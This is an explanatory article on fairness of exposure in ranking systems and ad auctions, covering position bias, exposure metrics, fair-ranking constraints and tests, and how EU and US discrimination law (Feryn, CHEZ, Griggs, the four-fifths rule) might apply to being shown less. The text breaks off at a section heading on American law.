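# Fairness of Exposure in Rankings and the Limits of Anti-Discrimination Law

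## How rankings share out attention and what discrimination law forbids

Fairness of exposure is a standard for how systems that rank people, products or posts share out their users' attention. Exposure means the expected attention that a ranking position or an ad display brings. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) points out that rankings, which librarians once used to find books, now order job applicants, holiday lets and articles, and that position in the list largely decides who gets the interview, the booking or the readers. Discrimination law, which forbids treating people worse because of characteristics like sex, race, age or disability, took shape around more visible acts, such as an employer refusing an applicant or a landlord turning a family away. Lawyers still disagree about whether it also covers a system that merely shows some people to others less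 often, or shows some people less.

A recruiter might type a job title and a few skills into a hiring platform and get back several hundred profiles. If the recruiter reads only the first thirty and writes to six of them, the candidate in place 140 has lost a chance at the job, though nobody turned her down. She is a ranked party, meaning a person, seller or creator whose place in the ranking is at stake.

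Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought Facebook ads for several kinds of work and targeted them all at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, 90 percent of the people who saw the lumber job ads were men, 85 percent of those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were women, and 75 percent of those who saw the taxi company ads were Black. A woman who wanted lumber work could therefore miss the ad. She belongs to the audience, the users to whom a system may or may not show a ranking or an ad. Computer scientists have designed their fairness measures mostly for the ranked party, while the leading legal decisions mostly protect the audience, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

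### From a score to a place in the list

Most rankings start with a score. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018) described how this worked in LinkedIn Recruiter, the company's search tool for recruiters. The recruiter's request, typed in or implied by a job posting, became a query that combined fields such as title, skills and region with free text. A search engine found matching members among hundreds of millions of profiles. Machine-learning models then scored the matches in several passes, and the results page showed the top of the list.

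The score is an estimate of relevance, meaning how useful or clickable an item is for a given user or query. LinkedIn's engineers could not directly predict who would be good at a job. Accepted job offers, the next best measure, were often missing from their data or arrived late, so they used earlier signs of success, such as whether the recruiter would write to the candidate and the candidate would reply with interest. They trained the models on logs of what recruiters had done with earlier results. If recruiters mostly open the profiles at the top of the page, those logs partly reflect earlier rankings, and unless engineers correct for this, the next model will learn to treat a high past position as a sign of merit.

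Newer systems use a language model to score candidates. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a small model that grades how well a candidate fits a job from 1 to 5. The method averages all the grades, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. A candidate with a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5 scores 4.40. Another with 62 and 38 percent scores 4.38 and ranks one place lower. Using only the most likely grade would give both a 4, which is little help to a recruiter who wants an order, but the order now rests on a difference that no human reader of the two files would notice.

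When a system ranks people by score, each person's result also depends on everyone else's scores. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, contrast this with classification, where a system labels each item separately. Their running example is a university that adds up each applicant's school grades and two test scores, then interviews the top four. The fourth applicant has 10 points and gets an interview, while the fifth has 8 and does not. If an applicant with more than 10 points joined the pool, the person with 10 would come fifth and lose the interview, even though his own scores had not changed.

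### Position bias

People tend to look mostly at the top of a list, whatever its quality. This tendency, called position bias, is the main reason an item's place in a list matters.

Changing the order of results without telling users can show whether rank itself affects what they click. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006) reports a small user study of Google's results. Where a human expert had judged the first result better than the second, users clicked the first in 20 of 36 cases and the second in two. Those clicks could reflect quality alone, but in another condition the researchers swapped the top two results before users saw them, and users still mostly clicked whichever came first, even when the better one was second. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018)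 found the same dependence on rank in recommendations of academic literature, some of which were shuffled at random.

In hiring, time pressure adds to the effect. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri worked with the human resources department of a large European company whose staff screened applicants through a hiring platform. The screeners aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. They chose which of the platform's fields to sort by, including surname. They searched the whole pool in some cases and only part of it in others, and cared more about finding people who met the minimum requirements than about finding the best.

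When two candidates are both good enough and the screener needs only one, the screener picks whoever comes first in the list and never opens the other file. Alvarez and colleagues also simulated a screener who tires while working through the pile. This screener evaluated similar candidates differently depending on their position, even while meeting a quota for the protected group. A shortlist can therefore have the right proportion of women and still be unfair to particular women.

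Position bias also magnifies small gaps in score. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77 percent of the employers making that search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men on top. If attention falls with rank along a logarithmic curve that is standard in search research, Singh and Joachims report that the women receive 30 percent less exposure. Calculating exposure from that curve gives a larger loss of about 45 percent (an average of 0.39 for the women against 0.71 for the men). The average gap in relevance is 0.03, and Singh and Joachims note that prejudice among 3 percent of the employers could account for it.

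Which split of attention is fairer depends on the measure. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems for bias, includes a measure that calculates each group's share of all recruiter attention.

### How an ad finds its viewers

Advertising also uses a ranking, which nobody sees. Each time a user's screen has room for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. The outcome is ad delivery, the platform's own choice of which users, among those the advertiser allowed, see an ad.

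Instagram, which belongs to Meta along with Facebook, sets out the steps on a help page. The advertiser first selects an audience by age, location, interests and the like, or uploads a list of contacts. (For jobs, housing and credit, Meta limits the available categories.) When a user is about to see an ad, the system gathers all the ads whose selected audience includes that user. It gives each one a total value, and the highest value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

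total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click through to a website. Meta's models may base this prediction on the user's activity both on and off Meta's services. The quality score draws on feedback from people who viewed or hid the ad, and on signs of low quality such as sensational wording. Most advertisers do not set the bid themselves. They set a budget, and Meta bids for each user on their behalf. Imana and colleagues stress that this leaves Meta's machine learning in control of all three terms, none of which the advertiser can see.

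A neutral ad can end up with a lopsided audience. Suppose a sawmill bids 2 dollars for a click on its job ad and allows both men and women to see it. The platform predicts that 3 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click, and the quality score is 0.01. The ad's total value, which is the bid times the predicted click rate plus the quality score, is then 0.07 for a typical man and 0.03 for a typical woman. If the best rival ad is worth 0.05 to the platform for either of them, the sawmill's ad is shown to every man and no women. Even if the predictions are accurate, the one woman in a hundred who would have clicked never sees the ad, because the auction turns a difference in the likelihood of clicking into a difference in who sees the ad. In real auctions, rival ads and predictions vary from user to user, so audiences are skewed but not entirely of one sex.

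This can happen even if the platform does not know anyone's sex. Browsing habits and past clicks can act as proxies, neutral-looking features that stand in for a protected characteristic.

Prices and budgets can skew an ad's audience even when its content does not. Some users cost more to reach because more advertisers want them, and ads with small budgets lose the auctions for those users. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads for the same audience and varied only the budget. At very low budgets, over 55 percent of viewers were men; at high budgets, under 45 percent were. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites Lambrecht and Tucker's finding that an ad for careers in science and technology, intended to be gender-neutral, reached more men because women were more expensive to reach.

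Corpus and Koenecke add that the gap may also arise because groups engage with some ads at different rates, in which case better prediction will not close it. In their case, a US state agency advertised help for small businesses through Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally, but from April to November 2024 the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. Google guesses these labels and has none for some users, so the size of the skew is less certain than its direction.

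### What discrimination law forbids

Most of the EU's rules are in directives, laws that require each member state to achieve a result but let it write the details into national law. The main equality directives define discrimination in nearly the same words, so the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Race Equality Directive, can represent the others.

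Direct discrimination means treating someone "less favourably" than another person in a similar position because of race or ethnic origin. The directive also counts how another person "would be" treated, so this other person, called the comparator, can be hypothetical, and a claimant need not always find a real person who was treated better. Indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful only if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary.

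Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* that direct discrimination cannot be justified, apart from a few narrow exceptions, whereas a company accused of indirect discrimination can defend itself with a good enough reason. Indirect discrimination can break the law even when it is unintentional.

A Bulgarian case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015 shows how close direct and indirect discrimination can be. An electricity company hung its meters six metres up in districts where mostly Roma lived, and 1.7 metres up elsewhere, and said it wanted to stop tampering. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents, and left that finding to the national judge. If the company had other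 reasons, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, even if the disadvantage was not especially serious. The Court also held that the directive protected the woman who complained, although she was not Roma herself.

Zuiderveen Borgesius applies the same test to a case closer to the ad auction, in which an online bookshop sets prices by location to raise its profit and people in mostly Roma streets end up paying 20 percent more. The shop acts for profit and not because of anyone's origin, so this is not direct discrimination. It is indirect discrimination unless the shop proves that its pricing is justified.

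US law has a similar pair of concepts. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected ground. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. This concept is related to indirect discrimination but older, and comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Duke Power had openly discriminated against Black workers until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. It then required a high school diploma and a certain IQ score for some jobs. Fewer Black applicants could meet these requirements, which had no direct bearing on the work. The Court held that the Act also forbade practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer could show business necessity.

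Neither EU nor US discrimination law forbids unfairness in general. A claim must involve a protected ground, meaning a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, and must arise in a field the law covers. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, identify four EU directives as the most important. The table lists them alongside the main US federal statutes.

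| Law | Protected grounds | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Race Equality Directive (2000) | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, training, education, social protection, goods and services including housing |
| Employment Equality Directive (2000) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work |
| Gender Goods and Services Directive (2004) | Sex | Goods and services |
| Recast Gender Equality Directive (2006) | Sex | Work |
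| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (US, 1964) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Work; binds employers, employment agencies and unions |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (US, 1967) | Age, from 40 up | Work |
| Fair Housing Act (US, 1968) | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin | Housing, including housing ads |

Discrimination law does not cover every field. The ban in the EU's 2004 directive does not apply to the content of media or advertising, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Equal treatment between women and men*. In the US, no general federal statute forbids shops or online services from discriminating by sex. State and city laws partly fill this gap, including California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers all kinds of business establishments, and New York City's Human Rights Law.

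The lists of protected grounds have limits as well. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their flat number included a letter. That may be silly or unfair, but a flat number is not a protected ground. Using it becomes a legal problem when it works as a proxy for one, for instance because people of one ethnic origin disproportionately live at such addresses. A company can also deliberately choose a proxy to conceal discrimination.

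Under the Race Equality Directive, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. If the claimant does so, the respondent must prove that there was no breach. National rules may let claimants use statistics to establish these facts.

US courts divide the burden of proof differently. In a disparate treatment case without direct evidence, the claimant makes an initial case, the employer states a legitimate reason, and the claimant must then show that the reason is a pretext. The claimant bears the burden of persuading the court throughout. In a disparate impact case under Title VII, the claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the claimant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses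 to adopt.

All of this requires a claimant who knows that something happened. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that shoppers who pay a higher personalised price may never find out, and that even those who do won't know whether other people of their origin also pay more. The problem is worse with exposure, because the candidate in place 140 cannot see her rank, and the woman who never saw the sawmill's ad has no event to complain about.

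If both of them find out and go to court, the question is whether anyone treated them "less favourably". Somebody has to be ranked 140th, so the candidate needs a comparator, presumably an equally relevant man who was ranked higher. The only evidence that he was equally relevant may be the score she is disputing. The woman in the audience can argue that a vacancy she never hears of is as closed to her as one that an employer refuses her. The sawmill will answer that it excluded no one, and the platform will answer that it went by clicks and not by sex. She could also still have applied if she had come across the job somewhere else.

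## What fairness of exposure requires of a ranking

Researchers who study fair ranking start from the fact that a results page has only one first place, and whoever holds it takes attention away from everyone below. For decades, search engine designers followed the probability ranking principle, which sorts items by how likely they are to be relevant, highest first. By most measures of a list's usefulness to its reader, no other order does better. Singh and Joachims accept the rule for library books, but want rankings of people to serve the people ranked as well as the reader.

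*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum 2018) makes a similar complaint in terms of distributive justice. Attention and relevance need not fall at the same rate down the page. On a ride-hailing platform, drivers repeatedly ranked near the bottom could lose their livelihoods over differences too small for any passenger to notice. Biega and colleagues propose, as an explicitly normative claim, that people should receive attention in proportion to their worth for the task at hand. They use the system's predicted relevance as the best available proxy for worth, an assumption that critics dispute on separate grounds.

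### Exposure in numbers

The definition needs a weight for each place in the list. The usual choice is the logarithmic curve:

v(j) = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

where j is the position. Read literally, every user looks at the first place, 63 percent look at the second, half at the third and 36 percent at the sixth.

Some systems vary the order from one search to the next, so the general formula averages over the places an item might take:

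Exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) × v(j)

P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears in position j. If the order never changes, an item's exposure is the weight of its position.

The six applicants for a software job can now return, with the scores that fit the results Singh and Joachims published for them.

| Place | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
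| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Average exposure is again 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, a ratio of 0.55, while the women's mean relevance is 96 percent of the men's (0.78 against 0.81).

The standard quality measure would not detect this. It multiplies each applicant's relevance by the weight of their position, adds up the results (2.65 for this list) and divides by the highest total any order could reach. Sorting by score always produces that highest total, so the list gets a perfect mark. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, a 2026 paper on hiring software, makes the general point that a ranker can do very well on this measure while systematically ranking one demographic version of a candidate lower.

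### Three constraints

Singh and Joachims think no single definition of fairness suits every ranking, so they let the operator choose a fairness constraint. Their optimisation problem is to find the ranking that is most useful to the reader while satisfying that constraint. They worked out three constraints, each comparing two groups. In the formulas below, Exposure(G) is the average exposure of a group's members and U(G) is their average relevance.

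**Demographic parity:** Exposure(men) = Exposure(women)

**"Disparate treatment":** Exposure(men) / U(men) = Exposure(women) / U(women)

**"Disparate impact":** CTR(men) / U(men) = CTR(women) / U(women)

CTR is the expected click rate, which Singh and Joachims model as exposure times relevance, averaged over the group.

Parity gives both groups an average exposure of 0.55. The way to achieve this with the smallest loss of relevance is to alternate men and women down the list, starting with a man in half of the searches and a woman in the other half. This lowers the total discounted relevance by about 0.4 percent, which no recruiter would notice. But parity ignores relevance. When Singh and Joachims lower the women's scores to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the constraint produces exactly the same lists. Every second candidate is now nearly irrelevant to the employer, and the loss is about 21 percent.

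The second constraint requires each group's exposure to be proportional to its relevance. In the sorted list, the men get 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. A platform can reduce that ratio to 1 by keeping each group in score order and putting the three women on top in about 47 percent of searches. The women then average 0.54 in exposure and the men 0.56, in proportion to their relevance, and the list loses about 0.5 percent of its discounted relevance. Alternating the two groups, with a man first in 57 percent of searches, also brings the ratio to 1 and loses slightly less, about 0.4 percent.

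Exposure cannot always be made proportional to the scores. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, proportionality would require the men to get about 40 times the women's exposure. No ordering can achieve this, because on the logarithmic curve the bottom three of six places still get more than half as much attention as the top three. By this measure, the women would be overexposed even if they were ranked last.

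The third constraint, "disparate impact", concerns clicks, which are closer than exposure to what the ranked party wants. If exposure is proportional to relevance, clicks are proportional to the square of relevance, so the women, at 96 percent of the men's relevance, would get 93 percent as many clicks as the men. The constraint removes the further drop from 96 to 93 percent by equalising the two groups' average exposure, weighted by relevance. With scores this close, the result is almost parity, and the women come first in very nearly half of the searches.

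Singh and Joachims also tried the constraints on news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance already came close to satisfying the second constraint, so enforcing it barely reduced the ranking's utility. The third constraint reduced utility more, and parity reduced it the most.

To find these rankings, a program fills in a grid of probabilities, one for each person in each place, with every row and column adding up to 1. The quality of the list and all three constraints are linear in those probabilities, so a standard solver can find the best grid quickly. A second step splits the grid into a handful of ordinary rankings, each with a probability, and the system draws one of them for each search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list. One recruiter would then always see the men first, and another would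 always see the women first. The constraint holds on average over recruiters, but a vacancy with one recruiter gets only one draw, so the constraint may not hold for that vacancy.

### Fairness over many searches

Group averages can hide a lot. Singh and Joachims concede that under their constraints the individuals within a group still face the same steep drop in attention that they objected to between groups. Biega and colleagues therefore measure fairness person by person. Their definition, equity of attention, requires that for any two people

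a₁ / r₁ = a₂ / r₂

where a is the attention a person receives and r is the person's relevance. A single list will almost never satisfy this, since two equally relevant people cannot share a place. So the requirement moves to a whole series of rankings, in which each person's attention, summed over the series, has to be proportional to their summed relevance. The measure of unfairness is the total distance between the two:

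unfairness = Σᵢ | Aᵢ − Rᵢ |

A and R are person i's accumulated attention and accumulated relevance.

The first man in the example has 17 percent of the total relevance and gets 30 percent of the total attention. The last woman has 16 percent of the relevance and gets 11 percent of the attention. The third man also loses, with 17 percent of the relevance and 15 percent of the attention, but a comparison of men with women cannot show his loss because men as a group gain.

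Biega and colleagues correct these gaps as searches come in. The system tracks each person's gap over time, and before it shows the next list it looks for the order that reduces the total gap most while keeping a set share of the list's original quality. This limit barely restricts the order of the six applicants, since even the exact reverse order keeps about 98 percent of the quality, so in practice they would more or less take turns. Biega and colleagues add that everyone should get equal attention where an operator distrusts the relevance scores and can't fix them, or where relevance plays no part, as in a list of election candidates on an information site.

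Making up for lost exposure later works only if the later exposure is worth as much. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair ranking* that news goes stale and that candidates need to appear before the vacancy is filled. An applicant who reaches the top of the ranking a week after the hire gets no useful exposure. Early exposure also compounds, since later scores build on earlier clicks.

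Another approach keeps to a single query and looks at the lottery from which its list comes. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes an item's exposure under a randomised ranking policy as the weight of its place, averaged over the policy's draws. This is expected exposure, the same quantity that Singh and Joachims use. The operator then picks a target for every item and measures how far the policy misses it, for instance with

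loss = Σᵢ (Exposure(i) − Target(i))²

Comparing with a target also avoids an awkward feature of the ratio measures, which break down when an item's relevance is zero.

A natural target is equal expected exposure for equally relevant items. The result then depends on which items count as equally relevant. If an employer would call all six applicants qualified and draw no further distinctions, each should get an exposure of 0.55, and the sorted list misses that target by a total of 0.29. If a score of 0.82 counts as truly better than 0.81, the sorted list is the only correct one and its loss is zero. Systems that score to two decimals, like the language-model grader that separated a 4.40 from a 4.38, build the second view into the ranking before anyone has asked whether it is right.

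### Counting heads in the top places

An older family of measures ignores attention and counts how many members of a protected group appear near the top. In Zehlike and colleagues' survey, the university that interviews its top four applicants can require that women make up their share of the four, or that they do so at every cut-off down the list (the first two, the first three and so on). The second requirement matters if the interviews run in ranked order and the places may run out.

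FA\*IR, a method that Meike Zehlike and others published in 2017, turns the stricter version into a statistical test. Suppose a weighted coin toss filled each place in the list, with the protected group's chance set at, say, its share of the applicants. The test calculates how likely this process would be to put as few protected people in the first k places as the actual ranking does. The ranking fails if that probability is below a threshold. Because testing at every cut-off raises the chance of failing a fair list somewhere, FA\*IR tightens the threshold at each one to keep the overall chance at the intended level.

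In the example, the top three are all men. A fair coin lands tails three times in a row 12.5 percent of the time, which is above the 10 percent threshold, so the top three pass.

Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) object in *hyperFA\*IR* that coin tosses are independent, whereas each pick from an applicant pool changes who remains. Once a man has taken the first place, only two men remain among the five people left. The chance of an all-male top three is then 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, or 5 percent, so the same list fails. The two models give similar results until the list takes more than about a tenth of a large pool. The pool-based test also covers the bottom of the list. It flagged a ranking of one cohort of university students by grades, which the coin-based test did not, because all the women appeared in about the top 70 percent and only men were below.

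When a list fails, both versions repair it with as few changes as possible. In the example, the highest-scoring woman would move up to third place and the third man down to fourth. That satisfies the test, but the women's average exposure rises only to 60 percent of the men's. The test's result does not depend on how much attention third place brings, or on whether the woman who moved up had scored 0.79 or 0.03.

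### The four-fifths rule

Under the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.67, and the employer would be expected to explain the difference.

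An exposure ratio of 0.55 does not by itself show a failure under the four-fifths rule, because the rule compares selection rates and nobody has selected anyone yet at the ranking stage. The ratio of selection rates depends on which event counts as selection.

| What counts | Women | Men | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.55 | Fails |
| Place in the top three | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | Fails |
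| Place in the top five | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 | Fails |
| Appearing in the results | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | Passes |

A platform will prefer the last row because it returned every matching applicant. A woman who knows that the recruiter reads three profiles will prefer the second. Exposure falls between these two measures because it averages over readers who stop at different points. It is a demanding standard, since a list that alternates between men and women, starting with a man, has an exposure ratio of 0.75 and would fail. The Guidelines also allow for small numbers, so a gap among six people would be weak evidence in a real dispute, though the same pattern over thousands of searches might be strong evidence.

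The rule may be rescinded. According to the law firm NT Lakis, four federal agencies adopted the Guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of that statute, and effective 31 July the government's personnel office removed references to them from its rules. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued a final rule at the time of the report.

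The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII. Employers would have to argue over how large a gap matters without an official rule of thumb.

### The attention curve can reverse the verdict

Every exposure figure so far rests on the logarithmic curve, which researchers borrowed from the evaluation of search results. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) argues that this curve describes real readers badly. It flattens so early that, in a list of 100 results, the last eight would together get more attention than the first. It also has no adjustable parameter, so it implies that people read a page of web results the same way they read a stack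 of CVs.

They prefer a family of curves in which attention falls by the same fraction at each step, as it would if every reader had a fixed chance of going on to the next item. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) shows that current fairness measures still use different curves, including straight lines. The choice of curve greatly changes the figure for the six applicants.

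| Assumed attention | Women's exposure as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| Readers go on to the next profile 95 percent of the time | 0.86 |
| Logarithmic curve | 0.55 |
| Straight line, from 6 for the first place to 1 for the last | 0.40 |
| Straight line, from 1 for the first place to 0 for the last | 0.25 |
| Readers go on to the next profile half of the time | 0.13 |

If readers were patient, the list would pass a four-fifths test on exposure. The gap favors men in every row because they hold all of the top places. When the groups are mixed, the direction of the gap can change as well as its size.

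Sapiezynski and colleagues found this in real data. One of their cases was a set of Google results for "medicare reform", with each website scored by whether Democratic or Republican voters tended to share it on Twitter. Nearly all the results came from sites that Democrats tended to share, but the first came from a strongly conservative one. The page therefore leans left if readers spread their attention across the results, but right if most of them stop at the top.

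The researchers also studied a dating service, running the same query every 15 minutes for a week and collecting 672 lists of 100 profiles. They used software to guess race from the photos. White profiles came first in 54 percent of the lists, although they made up 48 percent of the people shown. Black profiles appeared more often than expected in most of the other high places. Under the steepest attention curves, more lists were unfair to Black users than to everyone else. If users looked at 30 to 45 percent of the list, more lists favoured Black users.

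These were illustrations, and Sapiezynski and colleagues accuse none of the services of bias. In their own test, they look for an attention curve that would make a list fair, then check whether real users plausibly read that way. On a CV search engine, about 92 percent of 412 result lists had such a curve. But when recruiters view between a tenth and half of the results, the range the researchers thought realistic, lists still under-represented women more often than men. That finding is more robust than any single ratio because it doesn't depend on one guess about how recruiters read. The platform could use its own click logs instead of guessing, but outside auditors rarely get to see them.

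An exposure measure can fail to reflect the list that users see. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, train a ranking model with a penalty for unequal exposure. To keep the mathematics manageable, they count only each person's chance of coming first in a lottery weighted by score. With the usual exponential weights, the six applicants have nearly equal chances, and the women's exposure is 97 percent of the men's. But the system displays people in order of those chances, so the three men appear on top. The penalty also applies only when the protected group gets less exposure than the other group.

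### What exposure leaves out

Exposure is valuable because it can lead to outcomes such as a sale or an interview. Patro and colleagues describe the difference between exposure and these outcomes as a gap between a measurement and what it is meant to measure. If employers discriminate among the profiles they read, equal exposure can still lead to unequal offers. One survey that Patro and colleagues cite found that the benefit of fair-exposure algorithms depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles.

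Two papers try to measure the benefit of exposure more directly. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) defines fairness over the income that providers earn from exposure, because two sellers with the same exposure can earn very different amounts when the relation between exposure and income varies by item. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) considers platforms that match people with each other, where the operator wants users to stay. It finds no reason to expect that exposure in proportion to merit will keep less popular users, since meeting a fair exposure target doesn't by itself make users stay. It treats fairness as a rough proxy for retention at best.

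Both refinements move the measure closer to what the ranked party cares about and further from what the platform controls. A search engine controls the order of a list, but not what a buyer pays or whether an employer is prejudiced. Plain exposure may therefore be the better measure for a legal claim against the platform.

### Same words, different meanings

Singh and Joachims named two of their constraints after legal concepts, and the names are misleading. They call one "disparate treatment" by analogy with medicine, where showing an item to a user is the treatment and the click is its effect. Groups get disparate treatment in this sense when their exposure is out of proportion to their relevance. The test measures only outcomes, whereas the legal term is about reasons.

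Whether a ranking meets the exposure constraint does not settle whether it involves disparate treatment in the legal sense. Suppose a platform sorts the six applicants by a score that takes no account of sex, and the women receive much less exposure than their relevance would justify. The ranking fails the constraint by a wide margin, but unless sex, or a proxy chosen to stand in for it, explains the scores, there has been no disparate treatment under the law, and the women would have to rely on disparate impact. Now suppose the platform corrects the gap by reading each applicant's sex and putting the women on top in 47 percent of searches. The ranking now meets the constraint, but in those searches the platform has placed three men lower because they are men. That is much closer to disparate treatment in the legal sense, whether or not the law would permit it.

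A platform could also mark one woman down because she is a woman and move another woman up by the same amount. The group's average exposure would not change, so the ranking would still satisfy the constraint, but the first woman would have a clear sex discrimination claim.

The mismatch matters more in EU law, where the nearest counterpart of disparate treatment is direct discrimination, which has only a few narrow exceptions. A reader who sees that a ranking has a "disparate treatment" of 1.75 might conclude that the platform has no defence, even though they cannot tell from that number why the gap arose.

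"Disparate impact" is a little closer to its legal meaning, since the legal concept also starts from outcomes. In court, though, the employer can still justify the gap, and the formula doesn't allow for a justification. The closest it has is the relevance score it divides by. The formula takes this score as given, but a claimant may well want to challenge it. Researchers don't agree on the label either. Zehlike and colleagues use "disparate impact" for a loss of opportunity that arises whether or not anyone intended it, and they measure it by differences in exposure, so the same gap is called treatment in one paper and impact in another. "Equity" also has two meanings. Biega and colleagues use it for attention in proportion to individual relevance, while Cartier van Dissel and colleagues use it for fairness between groups, even if people with similar qualifications then fare differently.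 If an audit reports that a ranking is fair under any of these names, readers need to know which formula it used.

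## The case that discrimination law already covers being shown less

The woman who never saw the sawmill's job ad was not refused anything, and neither was the candidate in place 140. Lawyers who think existing law protects both people argue that a claim does not require a refusal. A claimant under the EU directives has to show less favourable treatment or a particular disadvantage, and some American statutes use even looser wording. Courts applied such wording to lost information and lost chances decades before ad auctions existed. Since February 2025, two European equality bodies and an American trial judge have applied similar rules to Meta's ad delivery.

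### Discrimination without a victim

In 2005 a director of Feryn, a Belgian company that sold and installed garage doors, said publicly that the firm needed fitters but would not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's public equality body sued. The first judge dismissed the case because nobody had shown that the company had turned an applicant away. The equality body appealed, and the Brussels labour court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether discrimination can exist under the Race Equality Directive when no rejected applicant can be identified.

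In 2008, in case C-54/07, the EU Court of Justice held that an employer discriminates directly if it publicly says it will not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even when there is no identifiable victim, because the statement is likely to put those people off applying and so hinder their access to work. The Race Equality Directive aims for a labour market open to everyone, and the Court thought this would be hard to achieve if the law applied only after an unsuccessful candidate had sued. The statement also raised a presumption that the company's hiring was discriminatory, which the company could rebut by showing that its actual practice was different. Belgium had to provide an effective sanction even though there was no victim to compensate. In 2020 the Court applied the same reasoning to an Italian lawyer who had said on the radio that he would not want gay people working in his firm,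 which was not recruiting at the time.

Feryn matters for ad delivery because the harm came before any application. People who might have become fitters never applied, much as the woman who might have worked at the sawmill never clicked on the ad. The would-be fitters, however, knew that there was a job. Discrimination is also harder to prove against a platform, because Feryn's director had publicly stated his reasons and there is no such statement from a platform. A claimant relying on Feryn against a platform therefore still has to prove less favourable treatment, probably with statistics, but does not have to produce a particular woman who wanted the job.

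The Bulgarian electricity case, CHEZ (C-83/14), shows how little harm a claimant needs to prove. Every household in the mostly Roma district still got electricity, but the meters were six metres up, so residents could hardly read them to check how much they were using. Bulgarian law counted treatment as less favourable only if it harmed a person's rights or legitimate interests, and the Court held that the directive rules out this condition. The Court also held that indirect discrimination does not require a serious disadvantage.

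The residents lost information about a service that they otherwise received in full. A person who sees fewer job ads than her neighbour loses something similar.

The Court also told the Bulgarian judge that some of the company's conduct could point to direct discrimination. The company had suggested, as if it were common knowledge, that Roma did most of the tampering, and it had hung the meters high for everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered with one. A model that shows fewer sawmill ads to every woman because most women ignore them also treats individuals according to their group's behaviour, though it bases this on click data. The comparison fails on stigma. The Court described the practice as offensive and stigmatising, and anyone in the district could see the meters, but nobody notices an ad that was shown to someone else.

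### Lost chances in American law

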